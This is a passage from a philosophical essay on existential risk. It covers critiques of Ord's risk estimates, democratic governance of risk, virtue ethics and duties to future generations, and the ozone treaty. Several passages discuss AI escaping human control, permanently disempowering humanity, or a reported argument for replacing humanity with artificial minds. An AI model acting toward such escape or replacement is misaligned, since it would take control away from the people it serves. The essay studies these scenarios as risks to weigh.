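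A typology Bostrom published in 2013 shows this outlook most clearly. He counted it as an existential catastrophe if humanity permanently failed to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest possible productivity and control over nature. By this definition, people who lived sustainably and as equals for the next billion years without much new technology would have suffered an existential catastrophe, as they would if they had all died in a nuclear war. Bostrom could reply that the two outcomes need not be equally bad. But he thinks this category deserves priority, and many people would be surprised to find the peaceful billion years in it. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers called themselves consequentialists, and total utilitarians can only be a fraction of those.

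Ord's own definition refers only to humanity's "longterm potential", which seems more neutral. Cremer and Kemp reply that he gives "potential" a similar meaning. He describes settling space at length and with admiration, and he counts a permanent return to life without farming as a catastrophe. People who care most about freedom or equality might not agree. Ord also hopes that humanity can make itself safe before debating what its potential is, but protecting humanity from permanent dystopias requires deciding which futures are dystopias. Ord's best answer, which Cremer and Kemp partly concede, is that almost everyone would reject some futures, such as a nuclear winter, and we can start with those.

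They also complain that the definition is too vague for measurement. It doesn't specify how much potential humanity must lose, or how sure we must be that the loss is permanent. Two researchers could agree on every fact about a possible world government and still disagree about whether it was an existential risk.

For these reasons they want to divide the field into four. Extinction ethics would ask whether and why human extinction would be bad. Existential ethics would ask which forms of society are good, now and in the far future. The other two fields would study extinction risks, which could kill everyone, and catastrophic risks, which could cause global disasters. A volcanologist would then not need a view on posthuman happiness to estimate the chance that an eruption would kill everyone. Two volcanologists could agree on that estimate even if one thought extinction terrible because of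 the suffering involved, as the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns does, and the other because trillions of people would never live.

The division works well for extinction but less well for permanent dystopias, where the facts and the ethics have to be considered together. Cremer and Kemp suggest starting with dystopias that most moral theories would reject. That seems workable, though Ord could say something similar in his own defence.

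Values also affect which remedies people propose. Cremer and Kemp think the field too readily assumes that nobody can stop a powerful technology, and that the best plan is therefore to develop the safer ones first. Ord, for instance, recommended research into aligned AI over delaying or halting AI. Cremer and Kemp point out that governments have sometimes stopped developing a technology. After the United States tried to prolong the monsoon over Vietnam to disrupt enemy supplies, a 1976 convention banned the hostile use of weather modification, and research on it seems to have dwindled. This one example shows that halting AI is an open question, but not that governments could do it, because AI is worth far more to them.

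Cremer and Kemp conclude that "Choosing which risks to take must be a democratic endeavour." They define a democratic procedure as one in which a varied group of equals deliberates and then combines its preferences, for example by voting. They would survey the public and hold assemblies where people from around the world discuss the futures they want. They would also recruit researchers with a wider range of backgrounds and beliefs. Most importantly, experts' policies for reducing the risks would have to go through deliberative assemblies and win the approval of ordinary citizens.

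They offer three reasons. The future of humanity belongs to everyone, so excluding anybody's views requires a strong justification. According to theoretical work they cite, diverse groups can solve hard problems better than uniform groups of more able people. And voters can block a dangerous scheme that a small group of experts has convinced itself to support. The last reason is the most convincing, because governments have often used emergencies to take powers they later kept. The second is weaker for highly technical questions. A diverse group may well notice a harm that specialists have overlooked, but it is unlikely to calculate the charge of a strangelet better than physicists would.

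Cremer and Kemp thus make all three objections. They doubt the probabilities, though better evidence could reassure them. They also think researchers have defined the harm by their own values, and they object to letting a minute chance of an astronomical gain outweigh living people. More precise estimates would not resolve the last two objections. Unlike Winner, who wanted people to avoid the word "risk", they would keep risk analysis but not let the analysts make the final judgement.

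### Vulnerability and exposure

A list like Ord's is organised by what might strike us. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, argue that this is only part of the problem. They borrow a formula from the study of natural disasters:

risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the outside source of danger, such as an eruption. Vulnerability is a weakness in human systems that makes people more likely to succumb to the hazard, and exposure is how far the hazard reaches those systems. Suppose a solar storm of a certain strength has a 10% chance of occurring this century, a 50% chance of reaching the power grids people depend on if it occurs, and a 20% chance of causing a collapse nobody can repair if it reaches them. The risk is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1%. Nobody can prevent solar storms, but strengthening the grids enough to cut the 20% to 10% would halve the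 risk.

Cremer and Kemp give an example of a risk that a list of hazards would miss. Governments might cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The spraying might be fairly safe in itself, but if a war or an eruption stopped it for long enough, the warming it had masked would arrive quickly. People might have survived the same war in a world that didn't depend on the spraying.

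Liu and colleagues call disasters that build up through such weaknesses "boring apocalypses", because they lack a single dramatic cause. They think research on AI has concentrated too much on a superintelligence that escapes human control. More limited systems could help the police catch someone engineering a plague, but they could also help a totalitarian government find its opponents. They could make nuclear war more likely, too, by revealing where a country hides its nuclear missiles. Liu and colleagues also fear that politicians will pay for a simple technical remedy and then consider the problem solved.

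This is mainly the first objection. If analysts leave out the indirect routes to disaster, their probabilities will be wrong, but a better model can include those routes, much as Rasmussen's event trees included the failure of emergency cooling. Ord had already allowed for what he calls risk factors, which make other catastrophes more likely, though he still gave priority to direct threats. One weakness of the formula is that its three terms affect one another. A pandemic that kills engineers also weakens the grid, so an analyst who estimated each term separately would get the wrong product. Disaster planners have nevertheless found the distinction between the terms useful. *What could go wrong?* describes a 2023 report in which the United Nations disaster agency looks for hazards that could escalate when they combine with certain vulnerabilities and exposures.

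### What Ord's defenders can say

Critics who distrust probabilities still express them in words. Cremer and Kemp call developing advanced AI a particularly risky course, and they want researchers to set aside highly improbable dangers. They also think it "vanishingly unlikely" that ordinary citizens would sacrifice a billion people for a tiny improvement in humanity's chance of reaching utopia. Words avoid suggesting false precision, but they are harder to check than numbers, and two people can agree that something is unlikely while one means 30% and the other 1%. Beard and colleagues recommend the IPCC's practice of stating separately how likely something is and how confident scientists are in that judgement. An analyst could then write that a catastrophe from AI has a 10% chance and that confidence in this figure is low.

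Governments also have to decide what to spend money on. Beard and colleagues argue that setting priorities, or weighing a technology that reduces one danger while increasing another, requires some quantification. Rough figures are often enough. Ord's estimate for AI is 100,000 times his estimate for asteroids, so even if the AI figure were ten times too high and the asteroid figure ten times too low, AI would still be a thousand times more dangerous. But his margin of error is too wide to rank engineered pandemics, at one in 30, above his group of other dangers, at one in 50.

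Public deliberation, like a vote on nuclear waste, leaves out people not yet born. Cremer and Kemp expect voters to reject global dangers partly out of self-interest, since they could be among the dead. That may work for a nuclear war next year, but it works much less well for a policy that requires a small sacrifice from today's voters to prevent a collapse in two hundred years. Citizens are not purely selfish, though, and climate assemblies have recommended sweeping changes, including laws against destroying ecosystems. An assembly could also appoint some members to argue for later generations, although they would have to guess what those generations would want. No assembly can claim the consent of the unborn, but experts have no better claim to decide alone, because the unborn didn't choose Ord to speak for them either.

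Ord could add that people with other moral views have their own reasons to care, including duties between generations and what he calls civilisational virtues. Cremer and Kemp accept that these are reasons to worry about extinction but deny that they support strong longtermism.

### The argument over AI

Much of this dispute has concerned AI since 2023, when leading researchers publicly compared the danger of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor grant that waiting for concrete evidence of such a danger may mean waiting too long. But governments must set priorities, and they sensibly spend little on alien invasions. An estimated 10% chance of extinction within a few decades would put AI near the top of the list, so it matters whether anyone can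 know that the estimate is right, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can.

Past data are little help here. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that a trend line through deaths from AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe existing systems, and people are worried about future ones. Ord's talk shows how quickly the systems can change. In 2020 he mainly feared agents that pursue their own goals, and by 2024 he took some comfort from the fact that language models were not inherently agents. Companies have since built many agents out of language models, so there is now much less reason for that comfort.

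Ranking dangers can also exaggerate whichever comes first. Suppose ten dangers each have a true probability of one in 1,000, and an analyst is equally likely to estimate each of them ten times too high or ten times too low. The danger at the top of her list will appear to have a probability of one in 100 unless she underestimates all ten, which has a probability of one in 1,024. AI tops Ord's list and is among the hardest dangers to estimate. An analyst can correct for this by moving her least certain figures towards what she would have expected before looking at the evidence. For human extinction, though, people disagree about what to expect beforehand almost as much as about the final figure.

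In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI. One argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Another speculated that using language models as agents might lower the chance of a catastrophe to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues think that such figures give an impression of objectivity and make their authors look like experts on the future. They also complain that hardly any of the papers discuss the companies, computer chips and politics that AI depends on. They would rather study how people are using AI now.

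The review is right that a number can sound more scientific than it is. It also warns that speculation about catastrophe may draw limited attention away from present harms. Whether this claim about priorities is correct depends partly on how likely the catastrophe is. The reviewers gathered their papers in September 2024, so the review has little on the more capable systems that followed.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), Sienicki and Sienicki declined to give a single probability. They separate three outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live in comfort but have no influence over the future and no realistic way to regain it. Each might be reached by a different route. An argument that AI would cause extinction, for instance, might have to show that an AI system causes serious harm,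 that the harm spreads, that attempts to stop it fail, that civilisation breaks down and that the survivors cannot recover. Evidence for one of these steps is not evidence for the others.

Forecasters who reason in this way can end up far apart. If an argument has six steps, a forecaster who gives each an 80% chance, given the ones before it, gets 26%, while one who gives each 50% gets 1.6%. The difference might come from modest disagreements at every step, which a reader couldn't see from a single figure. Sienicki and Sienicki add that several routes may lead to the same outcome and that the steps may overlap, so they reject any single equation for all risk from AI. They define a gap between what AI systems can do and people's ability to control them, but admit that there is no agreed scale for measuring either.

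Separating the outcomes matters for policy. Suppose two advisers both put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10%. One is thinking of an engineered plague and wants tighter control of laboratories. The other is thinking of governments that gradually hand over every important decision to AI, and wants legal limits on what they may delegate. A minister who heard only the 10% figure would not know that the advisers wanted different policies.

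Forecasters could answer much of this criticism by giving a separate estimate for each outcome and showing how they reached it. A minister with a limited budget would still have to judge how bad permanent disempowerment would be compared with extinction, which a forecast cannot determine. In the model of Russell and Hook's quarrel, the choice between surrender and nuclear war depended partly on the same judgement, expressed as the value *t*.

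## The donor who sells the family home: what virtue asks on behalf of the far future

Someone who accepts Ord's estimate, or the arithmetic of Greaves and MacAskill, might conclude that almost any sacrifice for humanity's future is worth making. Tony Milligan imagined such a person in a 2013 lecture. Greg, an upstanding citizen, learns that the Earth will not stay habitable for ever and decides that nothing matters more. He tries and fails to convince his family. Over the next few weeks the television, some jewellery and the wine collection disappear. When estate agents arrive to show buyers round the house, the family puts a stop to it, and Greg admits that he has been giving the money to research on space colonisation.

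### What Greg gets wrong

According to GCRI, Milligan said that Greg may look like the perfect consequentialist but has lost his grasp of the good life. Virtue ethicists want people to develop good traits in themselves and encourage them in others. Greg is generous to strangers he will never meet, but he deceives his family and sells things that are presumably not his alone. He also lacks practical wisdom, because the danger he fears is about a billion years away and another year of trying to persuade his family would have made almost no difference to it.

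Baum replied that Greg is probably a poor consequentialist too, because he is making himself an outcast, which will make it harder for him to do good later. Baum thought people who ignore the virtues were unlikely to produce the best results. That is probably true of most people who behave like Greg, but it makes the objection to Greg depend on what happens next. Suppose he had secretly taken $400,000 from his wife's savings and spent it on asteroid defence. At the $400 per expected life that Greaves and colleagues calculated, he would have saved a thousand future people in expectation. He would still have robbed his wife, even if she died without finding out and he lost nobody's trust.

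A consequentialist can answer that people who allow themselves such thefts usually do more harm than good, so it is better never to consider them. This is a sensible policy, but it doesn't explain why the theft was wrong if it produced the best result. Baum thought that most versions of the two theories would still conflict in some cases.

### The pull of people close to us

Greg's faults all concern people near him, which suggests a more general problem. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man who can save either his wife or some strangers. If the man stops to ask whether morality permits him to prefer his wife, Williams wrote, he has "one thought too many". If a good husband shouldn't stop to consider strangers whose lives are in danger now, it is hard to see why he should consider people who might live in a million years.

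Michael Slote, who bases ethics on empathy, accepts something close to this conclusion. He thinks an empathetic person will care more about miners who are trapped underground now than about people who would die in later accidents, even if safety measures would save more lives than a rescue. Suppose a mining company can spend a million dollars either on rescuing five trapped men or on ventilation that would save twenty lives over the next thirty years. Most people would want it to rescue the men. But a company that paid for every rescue and never for ventilation would be reckless, so there must be more to good character than this kind of empathy.

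One response is to extend a familiar virtue, such as benevolence, to distant generations. Another is to add a new virtue, such as farsightedness. The philosopher R. F. Runge thinks new virtues would be ad hoc and fears that extending the old ones would undermine what distinguishes virtue ethics from consequentialism. Runge argues instead that the idea of a good human being already includes a concern for humanity's long-term survival.

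### From a good goose to a duty to the future

Runge starts from neo-Aristotelian naturalism, which the philosophers Philippa Foot, Rosalind Hursthouse and Michael Thompson developed. On this theory, to call a living thing good is to compare it with the way of life of its species, which these philosophers call its life-form. A red bird is red in the same way as a red car, but a good goose is good only *as a goose*, for instance because it warns the flock of predators. A film crew that trains an owl to screech whenever a wicked sorcerer appears doesn't make it a better owl.

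A description of a life-form has to cover a whole life cycle, including reproduction. It isn't a set of statistics, so it can be true that tadpoles grow into frogs even though most tadpoles die young. Runge draws a second premise from this, that a description can't be valid if the species would die out when its members lived up to it. Suppose someone claimed that mute swans pair for life and lay a single egg. Each generation would be half the size of the last, and 1,024 swans would dwindle to one after ten generations. The description must also allow for the usual dangers. If one frog's egg in a thousand survives, a pair of frogs needs to lay about 2,000 eggs to replace itself.

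Runge does not treat every danger as a usual one. If the only trap in a forest happens to catch the fastest deer, the deer was unlucky, and there was nothing wrong with it. The Stephens Island wren was a small flightless bird whose last refuge was an island of less than a square mile. If a single infertile cat had killed all the wrens, Runge would call that an accident. But once cats were breeding on the island, they were part of the birds' habitat, and a wren that could not fly no longer had what it needed to live there.

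Humans can live almost anywhere because they rely on reason where other animals rely on instinct. They know that asteroids have caused mass extinctions, and they could build something to deflect one. Runge would call it bad luck if an asteroid had wiped out humanity a century ago, but if one did so next year, Runge would compare humanity to a deer that failed to notice a wolf.

The last premise is that humans know they affect later generations. Eighteenth-century wrens could do nothing for nineteenth-century wrens, so they were good wrens even though cats would later arrive. Runge imagines Martians with an instinct to kill their grandchildren to show what changes when a species can affect its distant descendants. Each generation raises children successfully, but no valid description of Martian life could include that instinct, because it would end the species. Runge sees no important difference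 between these Martians and people who build a bomb timed to kill their descendants, or who knowingly use up what their descendants will need to survive.

It follows that greed cannot be a virtue, however common it becomes, if it leads people to knowingly let humanity die out, and that something is wrong with a society that encourages such greed. People therefore have a duty to sustain humanity, but not to make it as large as possible. Frogs need enough eggs to continue as a species, but they would not be better frogs if they covered the Earth. A billion people who could keep going indefinitely would satisfy Runge's requirement as fully as the 10³² people Greaves and MacAskill expect from settling the galaxy. Jonas also wanted humanity to continue without wanting to maximise its numbers. Milligan made a similar point about Greg's cause, arguing that preserving life would eventually require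 settlements in space, but much smaller ones than maximising it would.

### Does a description of a species bind a person?

The philosopher John McDowell imagined a wolf that acquires the power of reason. It could accept that wolves hunt in packs and still ask why it should not let the others hunt and then take its share. A person could likewise accept that human beings sustain their species and ask why *he* should help. Runge replies that people can't escape the human standard by distancing themselves from it, because someone who identifies as a Saturnian is still human. This answers a person who denies that the standard applies to him, but not one who asks why he should care about meeting it.

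Runge adds that people flourish only by living virtuously, so they cannot flourish while undermining their descendants' survival. Plenty of selfish people seem content, though. A virtue ethicist can reply that contentment is not flourishing. But if flourishing already includes virtue, the promise of flourishing gives a selfish person no new reason to change.

The requirement's implications for any one person are also unclear. A way of life can include different roles, as a beehive includes workers that do not breed. Humanity would die out if everyone became a nun, but that does not mean a nun has a bad character. A nurse who never thinks about asteroids may be an excellent person, provided that somebody else watches for them. Runge's argument therefore counts most clearly against a society in which nobody prepares for such dangers. It does not establish how much of the preparation Greg should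 do or pay for.

The weakest step is the last one, from what humans know and can do to what belongs in a good human life. People also know how to make nerve gas, and nobody thinks that making it is therefore part of living well. To say which abilities count, Runge needs a view about how people ought to use them, which the description of the life-form was supposed to provide. Runge could answer that foresight counts because humanity's survival depends on it. But for the wrens, only survival under present conditions mattered, so this answer assumes that distant survival matters for humans, which Runge still has to explain.

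Even if we accept the whole argument, we still don't know how safe humanity has to be. Whether the description of the frogs was valid depended on how many eggs survived. To apply the same test to people, we would need to know roughly how likely our habits are to lead to extinction, which is what Ord was trying to estimate.

### Reasons from love and meaning

A less theoretical approach starts from what people already care about. Mogensen raises a puzzle in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, which is that billions of people will die even if humanity survives. Survival seems to differ from extinction in that other people will outlive them, so we need to know why that matters.

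In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) argued that the survival of other people after our own deaths, which he calls the "afterlife", matters a great deal to us while we are alive. *After the Meteor Strike*, in the London Review of Books, describes his two thought experiments. In one, you know that a meteor will destroy all human life thirty days after you die of natural causes. In the other, which comes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, humans have become infertile, so the species will die out without anyone dying early. Scheffler predicted that in either case our projects would stop mattering to us and we would struggle to find joy.

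Schell had described much the same situation thirty years earlier. If people became sterile, he thought, they would see the futility of marriage, politics, learning and the arts, and might not want to go on living. These are predictions about psychology, and they may be too gloomy. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt replied to Scheffler that people could still care about whatever they value for its own sake. Someone might give up a long search for a cure for cancer but go on playing the piano.

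Schell saw a moral danger in protecting future people so that our own lives keep their meaning. We would then resemble a philanthropist who uses the poor as a "convenient prop" to demonstrate his moral superiority. He thought we must want people to be born for their own sakes. He compared this wish to the love of parents who want a child before there is one, and called the ideal "universal parenthood". Such love does not depend on how the child turns out, and Schell accepted that future generations would both do wrong and suffer it. But loving parents would hardly choose to have a child who was certain to live in agony, so this love cannot be quite as unconditional as he made it sound.

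His warning also applies to Runge, who says the survival of later generations matters to us because our own good life depends on it. A generous woman feeds a hungry man because he is hungry, and if she did it to stay generous, we would think less of her. Runge could reply that the theory explains why concern for the future is a virtue, while the virtuous person herself thinks only about the people who will live then. That reply is reasonable, but it means the theory leaves out her motive.

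In *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Scheffler (2018) argued that this concern comes largely from our existing attachments and from a "conservative disposition" to preserve what we value. Greaves, reviewing the book, identifies four kinds of reason he gives. We have an interest in humanity's survival because many of our activities would lose value without it. Many of us love humanity and would be distressed to see it harmed. We value things such as friendship, singing and jokes, which would disappear with us. Finally, future people depend on us for their existence, and we depend on them to give our projects a point.

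Greaves finds it "somewhat grotesque" to protect quadrillions of people in order to feel better about one's own life. Scheffler rejected that reading and said that we have this interest in their survival partly because future people already matter to us. Greaves replies that the interest then adds nothing to our love of humanity. She also objects that Scheffler describes what we care about without showing that we should care about it. Someone who asks why we should worry about future generations could equally ask why we should love humanity. Greaves herself thinks we love humanity because we recognise that future people matter, which utilitarians already held.

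Greaves is right that describing an attachment does not justify it to someone who lacks it. But acting from love and maximising total welfare can lead to different choices. The philosopher Derek Shiller has argued that if artificial minds would have much better lives than ours, we should arrange for humanity to die out and leave them the resources. This exchange would increase total welfare, but someone who loves humanity would have a strong reason to refuse it, just as parents would refuse to exchange their daughter for a happier child.

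The love also need not depend on being useful. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, argues that what matters is our attachment to humanity's future, not what we contribute to it. This seems right, because a dying man who can do nothing more for anyone may still care very much whether humanity survives him.

### Is humanity worth more than the lives in it?

Some philosophers go further and say that humanity is valuable for its own sake. Johann Frick calls this final value and compares humanity to a great work of art or a wonder of nature. Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that extinction would wrong people in the past who made grave sacrifices for later generations. Jonathan Knutzen, in *Unfinished Business*, develops the idea that extinction would leave important work undone, such as cultural advances that would make humanity's history more meaningful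 as a whole. Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, doubts that Knutzen has identified the right reasons to prevent extinction. Masny argues that if a meaningful history is like a meaningful life, it gives us substantially different reasons.

Frick's view would explain why we might want humanity to last without wanting it to grow. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns points out that we can treasure the Great Sphinx without wanting more sphinxes. But people die, so she thinks humanity is more like a forest, which lasts only if somebody keeps planting trees. Preserving the forest doesn't require planting a second one, though it is hard to say how many trees the first one needs.

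She also shows that "humanity" must mean more than living human bodies. If a virus permanently destroyed everyone's ability to reason, *Homo sapiens* would survive, but most of what we value about humanity would be gone. She would therefore define humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing.

Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues that we should be suspicious of any such special value. He compares extinction with futures that contain different mixtures of good and bad lives. Suppose there will be 1,000 future people and humanity's survival has a special value of 100. A life barely worth living counts as +1, a life barely not worth living as −1, and extinction as 0.

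| Lives worth living | Lives not worth living | Total welfare | Welfare plus special value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| 499 | 501 | −2 | 98 |
| 450 | 550 | −100 | 0 |
| 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 | −900 |

If only welfare counts, survival is better than extinction whenever the good lives outnumber the bad ones. Frick and the others must hold that survival can be better even when bad lives outnumber good ones, since they think humanity's survival makes up for some bad lives. If survival stops being better at 501 bad lives, its special value is at most 2, which is negligible. If its special value is 100, survival stops being better at 550 bad lives. But nobody can say why the value should be 100 and not 60 or 600.

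Fanciullo considers the reply that some mixed futures might be neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good. Similarly, perhaps neither Bach nor Einstein was the greater genius, and one more paper by Einstein would not have changed that. But a future in which every life is bad enough would be plainly worse than extinction, so there must be a point at which the futures become worse, and we still have no reason to put it in one place instead of another. He concludes that we have no principled way to tell how much special value humanity has, and that this is a reason to prefer the simpler view that only welfare counts. He does not claim to have proved that humanity has no special value.

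This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks humanity's survival could justify a great deal of misery. It is weaker as an argument that the special value does not exist, because people often value things they cannot measure against each other. A father may value his daughter's school concert without knowing how many hours of overtime it is worth. The simpler view also has implications that many people would reject, including the one Shiller drew about replacing humanity.

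### Whether the objection reaches virtue

Runge can avoid the table altogether. On Runge's theory, goodness belongs to living things as members of their species, so nobody can add it up across a population or put a figure on humanity's share. Extinction through greed would be bad because of what it showed about the people who caused it. Scheffler's attachments escape as well, since Fanciullo says in a footnote that his argument does not concern them. (Scheffler also believes that humanity has a value independent of our attachments, and the argument does apply to that.)

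The same cases can also arise as practical choices, however. Suppose that people in 2200 know that all later lives will be miserable and must decide whether to have children. Runge allows that it might be enough for humanity to survive in hard conditions, provided that people could still take responsibility or live virtuously. Some of those lives might be ones that Fanciullo would count as not worth living. Compassion would surely rule out creating generation after generation in agony, though. Between these extremes, a virtuous person would have to draw a line, and she would have no more of a formula for doing so than Frick has.

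That is less of a problem for a virtue ethicist, who relies on practical wisdom and does not claim to offer a formula. But two wise people might draw the line in different places, and neither could show that the other was wrong. Fanciullo's objection therefore shows that the arguments from virtue give little help in the hardest cases, though it does not refute them.

### What character can add

The physician Charles Bryan accepts this limitation. In *Virtue Ethics and Postponing Human Extinction* (2025), he proposes virtue as a supplement to theories about duties and results, and quotes Hursthouse's admission that virtue ethics gives no guidance in hard cases. He thinks decisions about humanity's survival should draw on wisdom, justice, temperance and courage, as well as faith, hope and love. In his view, the people who make those decisions should have these virtues collectively, even if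 no single leader has them all.

Part of Bryan's evidence comes from brain imaging. Studies of love and awe show activity in some of the same regions as studies of moral reasoning, which he takes to support the idea that love should inform wisdom. This support is weak, because two kinds of thinking can use the same part of the brain without improving each other.

Bryan's political proposal is riskier. He wants a central world authority to manage global threats, and rejects inclusive democracy because he thinks voters nearly always put their own interests before those of later generations. But it is hard to know in advance who will stay virtuous once in power. People would need a way to remove members of the authority who turned out to be vain or cruel, and Bryan does not explain what it would be.

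Milligan's more modest claim, that virtue should be used alongside other ways of deciding, fits Greg's case well. Milligan thought practical wisdom meant neither ignoring distant dangers nor letting them crowd out everything else. He agreed that much enthusiasm for space had been an escape from problems on Earth, but added that critics who press this charge too far may themselves be avoiding real dangers. Greg could have told his family what he wanted to do, given away part of his own income, and used the analysts' estimates to find a danger less than a billion years away.

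If his wife had agreed to sell the house, he would not have wronged her. Whether the couple were generous or foolish would then depend partly on what they had left to live on and partly on whether the research had any real chance of working.

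## The treaty that protected the ozone layer: can humanity as a whole be virtuous?

Greg and his wife could have talked over the sale of their house, but humanity has more than eight billion members, most of whom will never meet. Ord still describes humanity as impatient and imprudent, as a friend might describe Greg. If humanity can have faults of character, it should be able to have virtues too. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that protected the ozone layer, is an obvious possible example.

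### How the treaty came about

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would drift up to the ozone layer, break apart in sunlight and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The United States banned most CFC sprays a few years later, but factories kept making CFCs for other uses. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring.

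Governments adopted the treaty on 16 September 1987. Richer countries promised to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and poorer countries had ten years longer to comply. Governments later turned the cuts into a complete phase-out and created a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitutes. Every country has since ratified the treaty. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that administers it, the world had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances by November 2026. NASA scientists have simulated a world without any controls, in which two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065. That would probably not have been an existential catastrophe, but it would have harmed people everywhere.

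CFCs stay in the air for decades, so the ozone layer is recovering slowly. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the United Nations' 2022 assessment, which projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The full report of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of the year.

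The size of the hole varies with the weather. In 2025 it was the fifth smallest since 1992, but in 2026 it was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring because an unusually strong ring of winds trapped cold air over Antarctica. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that US government scientists still expect the hole to recover by the 2070s. They think the 2026 hole could have been one to two million square miles larger if the air still held the same level of ozone-depleting chemicals as in 2000.

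### Ord's sixteen-year-old

Ord gives five moral foundations for reducing existential risk. A catastrophe might kill billions of people now alive, and it would prevent all the lives and achievements that could have followed. We would also fail past generations, who left us what they had built in the hope that we would add to it and pass it on. If there is no intelligent life elsewhere, our extinction would leave the universe with nobody who could understand it or act for moral reasons. The fifth foundation concerns what Ord calls civilisational virtues, which are traits of humanity as a whole.

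Ord explains them by comparing humanity to a teenager. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000. If that million years were an eighty-year human life, humanity would be sixteen. Ord thinks it behaves like many sixteen-year-olds: its powers are growing fast, but it has little self-control and takes too many risks. On this scale a century lasts about three days, so a government that plans ten years ahead is like a teenager who plans seven hours ahead. According to an interview with Ord in the Los Angeles Review of Books, a more mature humanity would put as much time and talent into governing new technologies as into developing them.

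The comparison between humanity and a teenager who takes up smoking is imperfect. The teenager will have the same lungs at sixty, so his fault is mainly imprudence, but most of the people who released CFCs would have been dead by 2065. Humanity's apparent imprudence is often one generation's injustice to another, and people could stop it out of fairness without ever thinking about humanity's character.

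Ord leaves open the possibility that civilisational virtues are only a way of diagnosing weaknesses. If so, we can call humanity impatient the way journalists call a stock market nervous, and then look for institutions that would help people plan further ahead. But if humanity's recklessness is blameworthy in itself, humanity must be virtue-apt, meaning the kind of thing that can have virtues and vices, as a person can and a glacier cannot.

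### Sandberg's definitions

Sandberg argues for the more demanding view. He defines a civilisation as a cohesive social structure that coordinates people over long periods and distances, and that changes its surroundings in an organised way for systematic reasons that persist. It need not have cities or irrigation, and he does not use the word as praise. A civilisation can also replace its institutions and remain the same civilisation, as he thinks Japan did after 1868. He admits that people may doubt whether the whole world is coordinated enough to count as a civilisation yet, but thinks it could become one.

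A civilisational virtue is "an acquired trait of a civilization that produces good outcomes or is good ...". "Acquired" here means that a civilisation can learn the trait or turn away from it. Taken alone, the definition is too broad. In tea-drinking countries, the habit of boiling water for tea has saved many people from disease. The habit is acquired and produces good outcomes, but nobody would call it a virtue if people adopted it for the taste.

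Sandberg sees this problem and adds that we should care how a civilisation comes to behave as it does. Every civilisation plans ahead to some extent, but a *patient* one does so because it understands its situation and can restrain its short-term impulses. He explains humanity's becoming greener in the same way. Scientists noticed environmental dangers, activists and intellectuals publicised them, and governments and international organisations discussed them and responded with laws, treaties and money. The ozone treaty came about in almost exactly this way.

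He does not ask anyone to accept virtue ethics as a complete moral theory. A consequentialist can define virtues as traits that usually have good results, and someone who thinks morality consists of duties can define them as the traits of people who reliably do their duty.

Some philosophers would object that humanity has no feelings of its own. The computer scientist Ben Kuipers similarly argues that companies cannot take responsibility as people do, because they cannot feel guilt or shame. Sandberg replies that a company can still be open or callous, and that this comes from how it is organised and cannot easily be traced to any one employee. That seems true, but a person's virtue normally includes feeling as well as acting, so a kind man is sorry when he has hurt somebody. If a civilisation can be kind without being sorry, then "kind" means somewhat less when we apply it to a civilisation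 than when we apply it to a person.

### Does humanity have a character?

Past civilisations pursued similar aims in different ways. Vikings often spent a winter somewhere and stayed if it suited them, Greek cities planned their colonies, and the Chinese empire grew mainly by absorbing and governing its neighbours. Sandberg attributes these differences to how much a society values future gains, how much risk it accepts, how it forms beliefs and how it turns individual contributions into common action. Global civilisation must also do these things, and it could have done them differently, so he concludes that it plausibly has a character too.

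He considers the opposing view that all mature civilisations behave alike. History has not supported this so far, and technology may free future societies to differ even more, since scarcity will constrain them less. But his examples show only that separate civilisations can have different characters. There is only one global civilisation, so we have to compare it with itself at other times, or with what it might have done. For instance, governments could have waited for more evidence about the ozone hole. They did not, so we can reasonably call them cautious.

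There is also an old argument that humanity as a whole never really chooses. The Victorian historian Winwood Reade wrote that a single man is an enigma but that "as a whole he is a mathematical problem". Physicists can't predict how one molecule of gas will bounce, but they can predict the pressure of the gas very accurately because the irregularities average out. If history were like this, laws of economics or ecology would determine what humanity does, and humanity would deserve neither praise nor blame for it.

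Sandberg answers with an argument from the philosopher Karl Popper. New ideas change history, and nobody can predict an idea before somebody has it, so nobody can know where history is going. Small events also do not always average out. An earthquake can begin when one grain of crystal slips and sets off its neighbours. In human affairs, small events can create lasting institutions, as when the particular people who met at Bretton Woods in 1944 set up the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Two chemists' idea about CFCs is an equally good example, since it eventually changed the composition of the atmosphere.

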